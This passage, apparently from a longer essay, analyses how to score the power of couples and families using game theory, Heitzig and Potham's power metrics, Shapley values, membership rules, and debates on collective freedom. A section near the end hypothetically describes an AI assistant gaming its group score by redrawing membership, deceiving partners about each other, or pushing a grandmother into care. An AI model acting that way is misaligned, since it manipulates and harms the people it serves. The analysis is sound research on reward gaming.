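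Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, named this kind of situation the assurance problem and contrasted it with the isolation paradox. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, restates the difference. In the assurance problem, each person does best by doing her part if everyone else does theirs. In the isolation paradox, a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each does best by defaulting whatever the others do. A couple with an assurance problem needs only to believe each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, belief makes things worse, because the surer she is that he will do his part, the more safely she can skip hers, so there has to be a penalty for breaking the promise.

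Living together for a long time can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. After every round there is a 0.6 chance of another. Suppose one player cooperates until the partner defects, then always defects. Against a partner with the same strategy, this player expects 7.5 in total, whereas a constant defector would expect 7. Against a constant defector, this player expects 4, whereas another constant defector would expect 5. The repeated game is therefore a stag hunt, in which conditional cooperation is the better choice if the chance that the partner also adopts it is above 2/3. If the chance of another round falls below one half, constant defection is best whatever the partner does, and the couple is back in a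 prisoner's dilemma.

Larger groups find joint projects harder to complete, and may need much stronger commitment from each member than a couple does. Skyrms borrows Hume's example of two neighbours who can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, when a thousand could not. If a project needs every member and each is 95% reliable independently of the rest, a couple completes it about 90% of the time and a village of twenty about 36% of the time.

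### The hold-up problem

The possibility that a partner might leave can do damage even if he stays. Suppose a woman could learn to keep the books for her partner's workshop. She would have to invest 6 units to learn, and the skill would be worth 10 to the couple and nothing anywhere else. Once she has learned, she can't recover the 6, and he can insist on renegotiating how they share the 10. If they split it evenly, she gets 5, which is less than she invested. She can foresee this, so she doesn't learn, and the couple miss a net gain of 4. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It arises whenever one side must make an investment that is worth more inside the relationship than outside it, and the two can't write a contract that covers everything that might matter later.

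A promise to share fairly would solve it, if she could enforce the promise. A promise never to leave is less use than it looks. It stops him from walking out with the benefit of her work, but if it binds her as well, she loses her best reply to an unfair split, which is to go. (Whether couples really invest less in each other when divorce is easy is an empirical matter, and there are studies of it.)

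### Putting reliability into the example

We can now drop the assumption that joint projects are closed to unattached people. Say that they can attempt the same J projects, but that a project succeeds with probability 0.3 without the commitment and 0.95 with it. Capacity is awkward here, so we use goal-attainment power with ζ = 2, treating the pair as one agent with goals of its own. Each of the ordinary combinations counts as 1, because the pair can be sure of it, and each project counts as the square of its probability:

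Unattached: 64 + 0.09J

Married: 16 + 0.9025J

Power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of these sums, so a larger sum means more power. The married pair has more power if 0.8125J is more than 48, which takes at least 60 projects. This is up from 49 before, because the unattached now get a little credit for projects and the married no longer get full credit.

With exactly 60 projects, the married pair's sum is 70.15 against 69.4, so they win by about 0.02 bits. If q is their chance of completing a project, a small drop in q would erase this lead, because they need 16 + 60q² to exceed 69.4, which requires q above about 0.943. With 100 projects to choose from, the threshold falls to about 0.755, so the more projects a marriage opens up, the less reliable the pair needs to be at completing them.

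The choice of ζ also matters a little, since the number of projects needed rises from 60 to 74 as ζ falls towards 1. Heitzig and Potham choose ζ = 2 mainly for symmetry. Someone who can pick any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits, and they think someone who gets one of the k at random, whatever she does, should have −log₂ k bits. Only ζ = 2 gives that result. The symmetry argument is not based on how people feel about unreliable partners.

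### Free, priced and forbidden exit

One likely source of the 0.95 success rate is the cost of leaving. Suppose each unit added to that cost halves a project's chance of failure, which is 0.7 when that cost is zero. Three units then give a success rate of about 0.91, so the couple with 60 projects needs a fourth, which raises the rate to about 0.956.

But this calculation treats a penalty for leaving as if it were a prohibition. If leaving only brings a penalty, the 48 combinations that the couple gave up are still available to anyone willing to accept it. As the baker's promise to her sister showed, a penalty on its own doesn't lower empowerment, and it doesn't lower goal-attainment power unless it stops people from reaching a goal. The table separates penalties from prohibitions and keeps 60 projects throughout.

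| Terms of exit | Chance that a project succeeds | Sum of squared chances | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.3 | 69.4 | 6.12 |
| Priced, and they could always pay | 0.95 | 118.15 | 6.88 |
| Priced, and they could pay half the time | 0.95 | 82.15 | 6.36 |
| Forbidden | 0.95 | 70.15 | 6.13 |
| Forbidden, with a less willing partner | 0.9 | 64.6 | 6.01 |

Under priced exit, the couple keeps all 64 combinations and also gains reliable projects, so even one project puts them ahead of the unattached pair. The requirement of 60 projects came entirely from counting the other lives as gone. It is therefore easier to show that marriage raises a couple's power when people can leave the marriage.

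The measures make this result look better than it is, because they count whether the couple could leave but ignore what leaving would cost them. A divorce that took all their money would count the same as a cheap one, unless poverty then put some of the 64 combinations out of reach. In the third row, poverty does this half the time, and more than half of the gain over free exit disappears.

Forbidding exit does worse here than penalizing it, and may not even secure the projects, because a husband who can't leave can still stop working on the farm. The last row shows the case where being unable to leave makes him slightly less willing to work, with success at 0.9. The couple is then worse off than if they had never married.

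The table leaves out one advantage of free exit, which is that freedom to drop a bad partner can also produce reliability. Skyrms describes work with Robin Pemantle on stag hunts in which agents learn from experience whom to hunt with, and stag hunters come to seek out other stag hunters. If agents switch partners quickly but change their own habits slowly, by copying whoever does best, the hare hunters gradually take up stag hunting too. With random partners, everyone usually ends up hunting hare. In the example, people who have had time to choose well would therefore have a success rate above 0.3, and marriage would add less.

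### What counts as one project?

Everything so far depends on J, which depends on how we describe the world. We could count running a farm as one project, or count running a dairy farm, an orchard and a vineyard as three. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals distorts the score when some goals come in many more variations than others. If a couple has five joint projects and we split each into ten, they have 50, and the simple count now ranks the marriage first.

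The ranking changes only when we describe some outcomes more finely than others. If we split every outcome into ten, including the ordinary combinations, the comparison becomes 640 against 160 + 10J, and the threshold is still 48. A person who values family life can easily describe it more finely without noticing, because they can tell more kinds of it apart. Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a list of goals, but somebody still has to decide which states count as distinct in the model.

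The number of joint projects a married pair needs to exceed 64 outcomes also depends on whether a project replaces their other options or is compatible with them. The example assumed that each project replaces them, which suits a farm, and the threshold was 49. A vegetable garden might be compatible with all 16 remaining combinations. Each such project then adds 16 outcomes instead of one, so the pair has 16 × (1 + J) outcomes and needs four projects. If the couple can take on any combination of these projects at once, each one doubles the count, and three are enough.

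### How far ahead to look

If we look one year ahead and joint projects take ten years, J is zero and marriage counts only as a loss. A horizon of ten years or more includes those projects. It may also include the return of some options the couple lost, such as being able to move again once the children grow up.

But long projects need more reliability. If the couple has a 0.95 chance of lasting one year, their chance of lasting ten is about 0.6, and they would need 134 ten-year projects for commitment to rank higher. To keep the ten-year chance at 0.95, the yearly chance must be about 0.995. Goal-attainment power also discounts goals that take longer to reach. With a discount of 2% a year, ten-year projects, one-year alternatives, and the original success rates of 0.3 and 0.95, the number needed rises from 60 to 85. Since people tend to marry for the sake of slow projects, a measure that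 discounts delay will usually rank staying single higher.

### An assistant that binds itself

In Proposition 9, Heitzig and Potham prove that a robot trying to raise someone's power should generally commit itself, because there is a gain from assurance. The robot may bind itself at the outset to any definite course of action, and none is better than the one it would have followed anyway.

The proof compares the world where the robot has committed with the world where it hasn't. The robot acts the same way in both, so any plan the person might follow has the same chance of success. Only her beliefs differ. Without the commitment, she has to guess what the robot will do, and she may choose a plan that suits the wrong guess. The commitment makes her belief correct, so she picks the best plan. Her chance of reaching each goal is therefore at least as high as before, and so is her power, which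 increases with those chances.

Suppose a woman is moving house and a robot will bring a van to either the front door or the back. She must stack her boxes by one of the doors before the van arrives, and she might want to send them to any of eight addresses. If she guesses the door right half the time, her power with ζ = 2 is log₂(8 × ¼) = 1 bit. If the robot commits to the front door, where it would have gone anyway, her power rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

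The proposition assumes that there is only one person, that she is perfectly rational, and that the robot maximises her power without error. It also assumes that the commitment is binding and that she takes seriously every action the robot hasn't ruled out. Her possible goals must not depend on whether the robot has committed, an assumption that fits a van better than a husband, since many people want the vow as well as the help. The robot must also communicate its plan, although Heitzig and Potham concede that it generally couldn't communicate a complicated one in full. They therefore imagine a robot with a few buttons, each labelled with a course of action, from which she would choose one and press it to commit the robot to that course.

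A marriage differs from this in two ways. First, the robot commits to what it would have done anyway, while a wedding vow matters most when one partner would otherwise have done something else. Second, the score doesn't count the robot's own options, so giving them up doesn't lower it. If her husband is driving the van and promises to come to the front door, he can no longer choose the back one, and a score for the couple has to include that loss.

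## Combining members' power and deciding who is a member

A score for the couple has to weigh the husband's lost choice of door against what his wife gains from his promise. The simplest way is to add their separate scores, but the total doesn't show how power is divided between them. If one partner has 5 bits (32 outcomes) and the other has 1 bit (2 outcomes), their total is 6 bits, the same as if each had 3. An assistant that maximises a total may also help one person at another's expense, as Yang and colleagues found in simulated grid-worlds.

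### A rule that gives more weight to the weaker

Heitzig and Potham derive a different rule from nine axioms. Under one of them, individualism, the group's score depends only on its members' individual scores. Under anonymity, it doesn't matter which partner has the 5 bits and which has the 1. Under inequality aversion, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the group's score, as long as the weaker person doesn't end up the stronger of the two. Limited trade-off means that some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them.

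Two more axioms do much of the mathematical work. Independence applies when somebody has the same score in two situations, and it prevents that score from affecting which situation ranks higher. Together with some milder conditions, this makes the group's score depend on a sum in which each person has a term of their own. Delay invariance concerns what happens when everybody's chances shrink by the same factor. This takes the same number of bits off every score, and the ranking of situations has to stay as it was. Only three kinds of term pass that test: one that grows exponentially with a person's bits, one that grows in a straight line, and one that levels off. Either inequality aversion or limited trade-off then leaves only the term that levels off. The result is

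P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here I is a person's goal-attainment power in bits, the sum runs over everyone in the group, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much extra weight the weaker members get. With ξ = 1, the unequal couple's terms are 1/32 and 1/2, which add up to about 0.53, so P is about 0.91. The equal couple's terms are both 1/8, so P is 2. If the stronger partner's power grew without limit, the unequal couple's score would rise only to 1.

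The rule gives special protection to a person's last choice. Corollary 4.1 in the paper covers a group whose members have 1 bit each. If one member drops to zero, no gain to k of the others can make up for it as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1, which is one person when ξ = 1. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, sets ξ to 1 for this reason and relates the protection to the idea of minimal individual rights.

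The van example shows how strict this rule is. Suppose the door was the husband's only choice that day. His promise takes him from 1 bit to 0 and his wife from 1 bit to 3. Their total rises from 2 bits to 3, but P falls from 0 to about −0.17. If he had started with 3 bits and kept 2, P would have risen from about 0.68 to 1.42. Under this rule, a promise counts as a gain for the couple only if the person who makes it has enough choices left.

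The protection is incomplete. With ξ = 1, a family of three can take away one member's last choice and still score higher if the other two each go from 1 bit to more than 2. Preventing this in a village of twenty requires a ξ of about 4.3. The corollary also assumes that the others start with one bit each. If the husband starts with no choices and ends up with more than one bit, P will rise even if his wife loses her only bit.

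The trade-offs are milder between people who both have plenty of options. When a wife with 20 options loses one, P recovers if her husband, who also has 20, gains two. If he has 40, he needs to gain five. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme, and they single out the case of the last choice.

### What individualism rules out

Under individualism, what people do together still counts. If a husband would agree to run a farm with his wife, the farm counts towards her own score.

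This changes the number of joint projects at which marriage comes out ahead. In the earlier worked example, marriage cut each partner's options from 8 to 4 and raised a joint project's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.95. If J is the number of joint projects and ζ is 2, each partner's sum is 8 + 0.09J unattached and 4 + 0.9025J married, so the married sum is larger once there are five projects. When the couple was the unit, it took 60. Measuring the couple raises the threshold in this example because marriage removes 48 combinations from the pair but only four options from each partner.

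Five is too generous, because it assumes that each partner goes along with whichever project the other picks, which they can't both do when they pick differently. If each gets their way half the time, married or not, the number needed is 20, still a third of what the couple needed as a unit.

The individualism axiom rules out a rise in the score when every member has lost power. Anyone who wants to count a marriage as a gain even when it leaves both partners with less power of their own has to drop it. Heitzig and Potham's alternative is to score groups as well, and the simplest way to do this is to put the couple into the same formula as if it were a third person.

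Suppose that a wife and husband each have one yes-or-no choice, so they have 1 bit each and 2 together. If he then takes over, she has no choices left, he has 4 bits, and the couple also has 4, all of them his. With ξ = 1 and only individuals in the formula, P falls from 0 to −0.09. If the formula also includes the couple, P rises from −0.32 to −0.17, because his gain counts once as his and again as the couple's. Raising ξ to log₂ 3, about 1.58, would restore her protection, but larger groups would need a still higher value. So giving up individualism may remove the guarantee that nobody can trade away a member's last choice, even where the group has no joint projects that might justify the loss.

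### Dividing what the couple gains

Another approach is to keep the couple's joint score and divide the credit for it between the partners. Suppose a husband scores 4 bits alone, his wife scores 1, and together they score 6. The group surplus, which is the joint score minus the sum of their individual scores, is 1 bit. Alone, he could reach 16 outcomes and she could reach 2, which makes 32 combinations if they live independently. Together they could reach 64, twice as many.

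Lloyd Shapley published the standard method in 1953. Members join the group one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the total rises when they join. Since the order matters, the Shapley value is each member's average credit over all possible orders. If the husband joins first, he adds 4 bits and his wife adds 2. If she joins first, she adds 1 and he adds 5. His average is 4.5 bits and hers is 1.5.

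For larger groups, *Coalitional Game Theory in Power Systems* (2023), a survey about electricity networks, gives the general formula:

φ_i = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Here v(S) is what a group S can achieve, n is the number of people, and the sum runs over every group that includes person i. The fraction is the share of all possible joining orders in which i's arrival completes exactly that group. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that this is the only division that satisfies four axioms. They require that the shares add up to the total, that people who contribute equally get equal shares, that someone who adds nothing gets nothing, and that when two separate problems are combined, each person's share is the sum of their shares in the two.

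The husband gets three times as much as his wife because he could do more without her. Someone might call this fair because marriage should leave neither spouse worse off than being alone, and each gets half of the extra bit they gain together. They need each other equally to gain that bit.

The objection is that the starting points may not deserve that respect. Her 1 bit may reflect low wages for the work open to women in their town, or the marriage itself may have caused it. Suppose she had 3 bits before she moved for his job. If the calculation uses what each could do before the wedding, the separate scores are 4 and 3, the surplus is minus 1, and the shares are 3.5 and 2.5. If it uses what each could do today, the surplus is plus 1 and her share drops to 1.5. The same marriage is a gain or a loss depending on the date, and using today's figures gives her a smaller share because of what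 she gave up. The hold-up problem had the same source, since a partner who had invested in the relationship was left with few options outside it.

Either way, the shares only assign credit. The wife can't use her 1.5 bits on her own, and her share would still be 1.5 bits if her husband made all the decisions.

### Strangers and subsets

All of this assumes the members are known. Suppose someone counts a stranger in another country, with 3 bits of his own, as a third member of the couple. Nobody's life changes, but the joint capacity rises from 6 bits to 9. Scoring the surplus removes this effect, because 9 − (4 + 1 + 3) is still 1.

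The surplus also has faults. If someone adds an unconnected couple with a surplus of 1, the four people together have a surplus of 2, although again nobody has gained. A stricter test would compare what a group can do together with what it could do after splitting into two parts, using the split that loses the least. Two unconnected couples would then score zero, because separating them loses nothing. The surplus can also rise because a member has become weaker alone, so a family can score higher as its members become less able to manage without it. If the wife's qualifications lapse and her separate score falls from 1 bit to zero, while the couple still has 6 bits, the surplus rises from 1 to 2.

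Instead of choosing one group, someone could score them all, which means 15 scores for a household of four and over a billion for a village of thirty. To avoid counting the same power repeatedly, they should credit each group only with what it adds to the smaller groups inside it. The husband then has 4, the wife 1 and the couple 1, which adds up to the right total. (The Shapley value is equivalent to splitting each of these amounts equally among the people in that group.) But the calculation still needs a score for every group. *A Game-theoretic Perspective on Communication for Omniscience* (2015), which applies the Shapley value to a communications problem, notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of participants.

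People also belong to several groups at once. A woman may be a wife, her mother's carer and the only alto in a choir, and each group's joint capacity includes full use of her Thursday evenings. Computing the three figures separately and adding them counts the same evenings three times. This is the same error as in the stairs lamp example, where two people were each credited with a full bit for one light.

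### Children, absent relatives and estranged spouses

In these measures, membership determines both whose actions the group can use and whose power the score is meant to protect. One list serves both purposes for two healthy adults who live together, but not for a newborn, who has interests but can take almost no actions. *Defining the demos* (2012) draws the same distinction in discussing who should have a vote in a democracy. It argues that democratic procedures are about the agency of the people, so only agents can have the vote, and not everyone with interests is an agent.

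Counting the newborn as a member doesn't change joint capacity, since she adds zero bits, but it greatly lowers the score P under Heitzig and Potham's rule. Two parents with 3 bits each have a P of 2. Adding a baby with no power lowers P to about −0.32, even if the parents have lost nothing, because the rule now counts a powerless person. That drop may be appropriate for an assistant deciding whom to help, but it is a poor guide to whether the couple should have had the baby.

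Once she grows up, the two measures move in opposite directions. If she has 3 bits as an adult and lives independently, joint capacity rises from 6 to 9, so by this measure having more children always helps. P falls from 2 to about 1.42, although she is as powerful as either parent. Under the axioms, only an infinitely powerful newcomer would leave P unchanged, so every real child lowers it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions of population ethics, about how to compare futures containing different people, are likely to arise when the rule covers very large groups, but this example shows that they arise even in a family of three.

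The comparison between marriage and single life avoided this by keeping the same two people on both sides. A couple deciding whether to have a child can't do that, because the child exists on only one side. They can leave her off both lists and score only what happens to the parents, but that omits the person whose life is most at stake. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius treats as a separate problem the case of people who will feel the effects of a decision but cannot take part in it, such as future generations, and mentions that proxies could represent them. Parents often act as proxies for their children, but here they would be representing a child while deciding whether she will exist.

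It is also hard to decide whether absent relatives are members. A son who works abroad and sends money home does more for the household's options than a lodger who sleeps there every night. Household surveys need a definition to cover such cases, and the definition affects their results. Neither including nor excluding an estranged husband gives an accurate score. Including him in joint capacity means assuming that he and his wife can coordinate perfectly, even though they communicate through lawyers. Excluding him may mean counting the sale of their house as one of her options when she can't sell it without his signature.

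Individual scores have an advantage here. Calculating the wife's score doesn't require deciding whether the husband is still family, because his likely behaviour already affects her chances of selling the house. The same is true of the son's money and the grandmother's childcare. Someone must still decide whose scores to include, but these people affect the wife's score even if their own scores are left out.

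### Letting the group decide

Perhaps the family itself should decide who belongs to it. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, treat this as a problem of combining opinions. They point out that one dictionary sense of "family", people descended or claiming descent from a common ancestor, depends on what people believe about their descent. In their model, each person has a view about who is a member, including whether they are one themselves, and a rule turns these views into a list of members.

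A wife, a husband, a grandmother and a son who has cut ties may disagree about who is a member of their family. For example, the wife and the son might both count everyone except the son, while the husband counts only himself and his wife, and the grandmother counts all four.

If people decide for themselves, the family has three members, because the son has opted out. Kasher earlier proposed starting with those on whom everyone agrees, then adding anyone whom an existing member accepts. Everyone agrees on the wife and husband, the wife accepts the grandmother, and the grandmother accepts the son, so the family has four members. Junker (2022), in *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification*, describes "consent rules", under which a person who claims membership needs a set number of supporters. If that number is four and anyone may opt out freely, the grandmother is excluded because the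 husband does not support her, and the family has two members. The same opinions could therefore produce a joint score for two, three or four people, depending on the membership rule.

Kasher and Rubinstein prove that letting each person decide whether they are a member is the only rule that satisfies their five axioms. *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"* later showed that three of the five are enough. One of the original axioms already favours this rule, since it requires that the group not be empty if anybody claims membership and not include everyone if anybody disclaims it. Kasher's method fails this axiom but satisfies the other four. Whether the axiom is acceptable seems to depend on the group, since a person doesn't become a surgeon by considering herself one.

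They also reach a less welcome result for cases where everybody agrees that some of the people are members and some are not. If a unanimous opinion about a person must prevail, and a person's status depends only on opinions about that person, then the only possible rules let one individual decide everything. Majority voting fails because it can contradict what everyone agrees on. Suppose three people each exclude a different one of the three. Each person then has two votes out of three, so all three are members, although everyone agreed that someone was not. Saporiti (2011) gives a direct proof in *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem*.

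The result can also depend on whether the question is split into parts. Suppose a family consists of relatives who live in the house, and three people vote on an uncle. One thinks he is a relative and lives there, one thinks he is only a relative, and one thinks he only lives there. A majority thinks he meets each condition, but only one person thinks he meets both. Miller, in *Separation of Decisions in Group Identification*, looks for rules that give the same list of members however the question is divided. One such rule is to let people decide for themselves whether they belong.

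These models start from a given set of people whose opinions count. If the son is not a member, it is unclear why his view should matter, and the model offers no way to settle this. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan argued in the 1980s that democratic methods can't settle who the people are, because a vote on who may vote needs its own list of voters, which would require an earlier vote, and so on. Robert Goodin later called it the problem of "constituting the demos". Arrhenius says that little had been written on the problem before Whelan and Robert Dahl, and he disputes that it marks a limit of democracy.

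Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, sets out three main answers to the question of who should have a say in a decision: everyone affected by it, everyone subject to it, or everyone who shares a national, social or cultural affinity. These answers include different people when a family is thinking of moving abroad. An estranged father who would see less of his children is affected, a toddler is subject to the decision, and a married daughter in another city has the affinity. On Goodin's version of the first answer, almost everybody in the world could claim a say.

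*On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012) argues that theories which justify power by collective self-rule can't also settle the group's boundaries, because they already refer to the people over whom the power is exercised. The defence of measuring the family has a similar gap, because we can value what these people can do together only after somebody has picked them out. *Defining the demos* recommends shifting attention from who makes a decision to the limits on what anyone may do. For families, that would mean choosing fairly freely whom to count as members, while protecting everyone the group affects, including non-members.

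### What an assistant could gain by redrawing the group

The choice of members becomes more dangerous if an assistant is rewarded for the group's score and can influence who is in the group. Under each measure, the assistant can then raise the score without helping anybody. The table starts from the couple whose partners have 4 bits and 1 bit alone and 6 bits together.

| Score | Change to the list | Before | After |
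|---|---|---|---|
| Joint capacity | Add a stranger with 3 bits | 6 | 9 |
| Surplus over separate scores | Add an unconnected couple with a surplus of 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average of separate scores | Drop the wife | 2.5 | 4 |
| Heitzig and Potham's rule, ξ = 1 | Drop the wife | 0.83 | 4 |

The rule that does most to protect the weaker partner also offers the largest reward for leaving her out.

Treating several people as one can change the result too. *The Shapley group value* (2014) compares what a group's members are worth separately and when they commit to bargaining as a unit. Suppose two parents and a grandmother decide things by majority. Any two of them can win, so each has a Shapley value of one third. If the parents always vote together, they win every time, and their combined share rises from two thirds to one. If decisions instead need everyone's consent, voting together lowers the parents'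 share from two thirds to one half, because they hold one veto instead of two. An assistant that reports on a household's balance of power could therefore change the balance it reports by counting the couple as one or as two.

Even when the members decide who belongs, someone may be tempted to manipulate the result. *How Hard Is It to Control A Group?* (2016) examines how much computation an outsider would need to get the membership he wants, and Junker surveys later work. The outsider might add people, leave people out, hold the selection in two stages, or bribe people to change their views. Under Kasher's method, leaving out the grandmother would shrink the family to the couple, because nobody would then vouch for the son. Adding a resentful cousin who recognises only himself would leave the family with no members at all, because nobody would be recognised by everyone.

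Under some rules, finding a manipulation that works is so computationally hard that Junker counts the difficulty as at least some protection. That difficulty would be little help in a household of four, where an assistant could try every combination. Letting people decide for themselves whether they are members is safe against manipulation by adding, leaving out or splitting up people, because nobody's status depends on anyone else's opinion. But people can still be persuaded, and an assistant that talks with a lonely man is well placed to convince him that he is or isn't part of the family.

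Heitzig and Potham warn that training under their own proposal might produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world, which lead to wishful thinking. They also expect that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another when true ones would lower the total. For example, an assistant scored on a couple's joint projects might exaggerate to each partner how keen the other is.

Keeping the membership list out of the assistant's control stops it from editing the list, but if the list follows who lives in the house, the assistant can still change who lives there. Suppose two parents have 3 bits of power each and a grandmother has 1. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule with ξ = 1, the household scores about 0.42, but it would score 2 if she moved into a care home and dropped off the list. If she stays on the list wherever she lives, the assistant can raise the score only by making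 someone on it more powerful, and it gains most by helping her. The safest list therefore covers everyone the assistant might affect, but then the score no longer measures the family specifically.

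## Philosophical arguments about group freedom and the right to leave

A separate score for a family is useful only if the family can do something that its members' own scores leave out. Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether groups have any freedom of this kind. They usually start from the opposite case, in which the members' separate freedoms seem to add up to more than the group can do.

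### Ten people and one key

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen published a thought experiment about a locked room in 1979 and developed his argument in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). Ten people are in a room with a heavy locked door and one key. Any of them could pick up the key and let herself out, but the door would then shut for good with the other nine inside. Cohen also supposes that nobody will try. Each person is free to leave, because nobody would stop her, but only as long as none of the others uses the same freedom. Cohen called the group's inability to leave together collective unfreedom.

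Cohen put no numbers on the room, but counting options leads to the same conclusion. If the others sit still, each person can either leave or stay, which is 1 bit, so summed empowerment is 10 bits. But the room has only 11 possible outcomes, since either nobody leaves or one of the ten does, so joint capacity is log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits. If the door stayed open, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes and joint capacity would be 10 bits. The sum is 10 bits in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a room that only one person can leave from a room that everyone can leave. Summing overcounts here for the same reason as in the stairs lamp example, where it counted one light twice.

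Cohen was answering people who say that nobody has to stay in the working class, because any worker can save up and start a business. He replied that perhaps any worker can, but capitalism has room for only a few to do it. Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), thought that we could describe the workers' position without mentioning the class. Schmidt explains in *Does collective unfreedom matter?* (2020) that Carter counts the combinations of things that one person can do. A gunman who demands your money or your life leaves you able to keep either, but not both. Similarly, a worker who can leave the working class only by giving up her evenings and going into debt has fewer combinations than someone born with money, and she is also less likely to succeed.

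This works for the workers but not for the room, where leaving takes only some effort and nobody will get in anyone's way.

John Gray objected that a telephone network is like Cohen's room. It would fail if every subscriber rang at once, but nobody thinks this makes telephone users unfree. A village sickness fund is similar. Suppose ten women each pay in 10, and any of them can draw the whole 100 for a hospital bill. Only one can do so in any month, but without the fund none of them could pay such a bill. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of falling ill in a given month, a woman who falls ill will be the only claimant about 91% of the time. It is then nearly right to say of each woman that she can pay, even though ten such bills would come to 1,000 and the fund holds only 100.

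A gap between the sum and the joint capacity doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong. It matters when people are likely to want the same thing at the same time, which is true of prisoners but mostly not of patients. In *Freedom and its Distribution*, Schmidt (2013) suspects that this affects how we react to Cohen's room. We find it hard to believe that nobody will try the door, since anyone who saw the others sitting still would have good reason to leave, and the others would reason the same way.

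### Can the total change?

Hillel Steiner's Law of Conservation of Liberty holds that a society's total freedom is always the same. On his view, a person is unfree to do something only if somebody else makes it impossible, and no two people can be free to do exactly the same thing at the same time. His main statement of the law is *An Essay on Rights* (1994). A review, *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996), illustrates it with a bottle of beer. When I put the bottle in my refrigerator, I become free to fetch it and my neighbour becomes unfree to do so, so the total gain is zero. If Steiner is right, a marriage can move freedom from one person to another but can't create any, and we needn't ask whether couples gain.

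Steiner says that two tennis players can both be free to enter a tournament, but not both free to win it. The review replies that either finalist can concede the match, although they can't both do so. This case has the same structure as Cohen's room, and it suggests that two people can have the same freedom provided one of them doesn't use it.

Carter's counterexample is a room with ten places to stand and two people in it. If a wall divides the room in half, each person has five places to stand, for a total of 10. Without the wall, each can stand in any of the nine places the other isn't occupying, for a total of 18. The total rises because both people can be free to stand in the same empty place, even though they can't both stand there at once. The number of joint outcomes also rises, from 5 × 5 = 25 (4.64 bits) to 10 × 9 = 90 (6.49 bits).

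Schmidt adds that a man who breaks somebody's legs surely lowers total freedom, and that better sanitation raises it. Steiner could dismiss the sanitation example because he counts only obstruction by other people, not by dirty water. The shared room is harder for him to dismiss because it changes the total through that kind of obstruction alone. It also lets Carter keep treating a group's freedom as the sum of its members' freedom, while allowing that the sum depends on how they hold their property.

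### The power to shut others in

Schmidt also keeps the sum, but he changes what is added up. He compares Cohen's room with one where people can leave one after another, and looks for a reason to call the second room freer without attributing any freedom to the group itself.

Matthew Kramer had already offered an answer. In Cohen's room you can't leave without trapping nine people, and being able to leave without doing that is worth a good deal. Schmidt accepted this answer in his thesis, but in *Does collective unfreedom matter?* he finds it incomplete, because it covers only what you might do to the others, not what they might do to you. Suppose the other nine are convicted criminals who, if trapped, would serve only the sentences they deserve, while you are innocent and would be locked up for life. You have to wait two hours before you may leave. You would wrong nobody by leaving, so Kramer's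 answer doesn't explain what is wrong with your situation, which is that your whole future depends on the other nine for those two hours.

Schmidt's solution uses Philip Pettit's republican theory, which Schmidt's thesis had rejected. The article adopts it for this purpose without claiming that it is the better theory overall. On this view, the more power others have to interfere with a person without her control, the less free she is, even if they never use it. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. My friend has the power to visit me, but I can shut the door, ask her to go home, or call the police afterwards. In Cohen's room, you can only prevent the interference beforehand, by locking the others in before they lock you in. This lack of control makes each prisoner less free and so lowers the sum of their freedom. Telephone subscribers lose little freedom this way, because others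 could block their calls only by acting together, which they hardly ever do.

In a marriage, a husband's ability to leave gives him some power over his wife's plans. How much this power matters depends on what she would lose and what she could do about it. If the farm would fail without him, she would lose one project, and his refusal to keep helping is not the same as physically stopping her. If the house, her visa and the bank account all depend on him, she could lose nearly everything. The two couples may still have the same joint capacity.

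### A piano on the stairs

In Cohen's room, people can do less together than their separate freedoms suggest. The case for measuring couples depends on the opposite situation, where people can do more together. Frank Hindriks gives an example in *The Freedom of Collective Agents* (2008). Some people can carry a piano upstairs together, but it is so heavy that none of them can lift her share unless the others lift theirs. As Schmidt presents the argument, we therefore can't define the group's freedom as each member's freedom to carry the piano, or even to do her part. The group is free to carry it when it would succeed if it tried.

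Suppose that a piano goes up only if four people all lift it. If each person assumes that the others won't lift, each has 0 bits of individual capacity and the sum is 0. If each assumes that the others will, each has 1 bit, because she can help or spoil the lift, and the sum is 4. Joint capacity is 1 bit, since the piano either goes up or it doesn't. The sum is too low under the first assumption and too high under the second, and nobody in the group has the power to make either assumption true.

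Under Steiner's law, one person gains freedom only if another loses it. This is hard to reconcile with a case where four people agree to lift a piano, since the agreement makes something new possible and nobody seems to lose any freedom. Carter's measure handles the case better because it takes probabilities into account. It credits each person with being able to lift the piano to the extent that the others are likely to help, so the total is between 0 and 4.

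In his thesis, Schmidt accepts that groups have freedoms that we can't reduce to individual ones, but he leaves them out of his measure of how free a society is. He argues that if we count everything that any possible group could do, we reach the absurd conclusion that his own freedom grows because all the Schmidts, Schmitts, Schmitzes and Smiths could form a powerful organisation. If we count only what groups would be likely to do when a member wanted to take part, that member's own score already includes it, because she can rely on the group. For example, the score of a woman with three willing neighbours already includes being able to get her piano upstairs, so we don't need a separate score for the neighbourhood.

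This is persuasive within its limits, and it doesn't rule out a gain from commitment, since each partner's own score rises if marriage lets both count on a joint farm.

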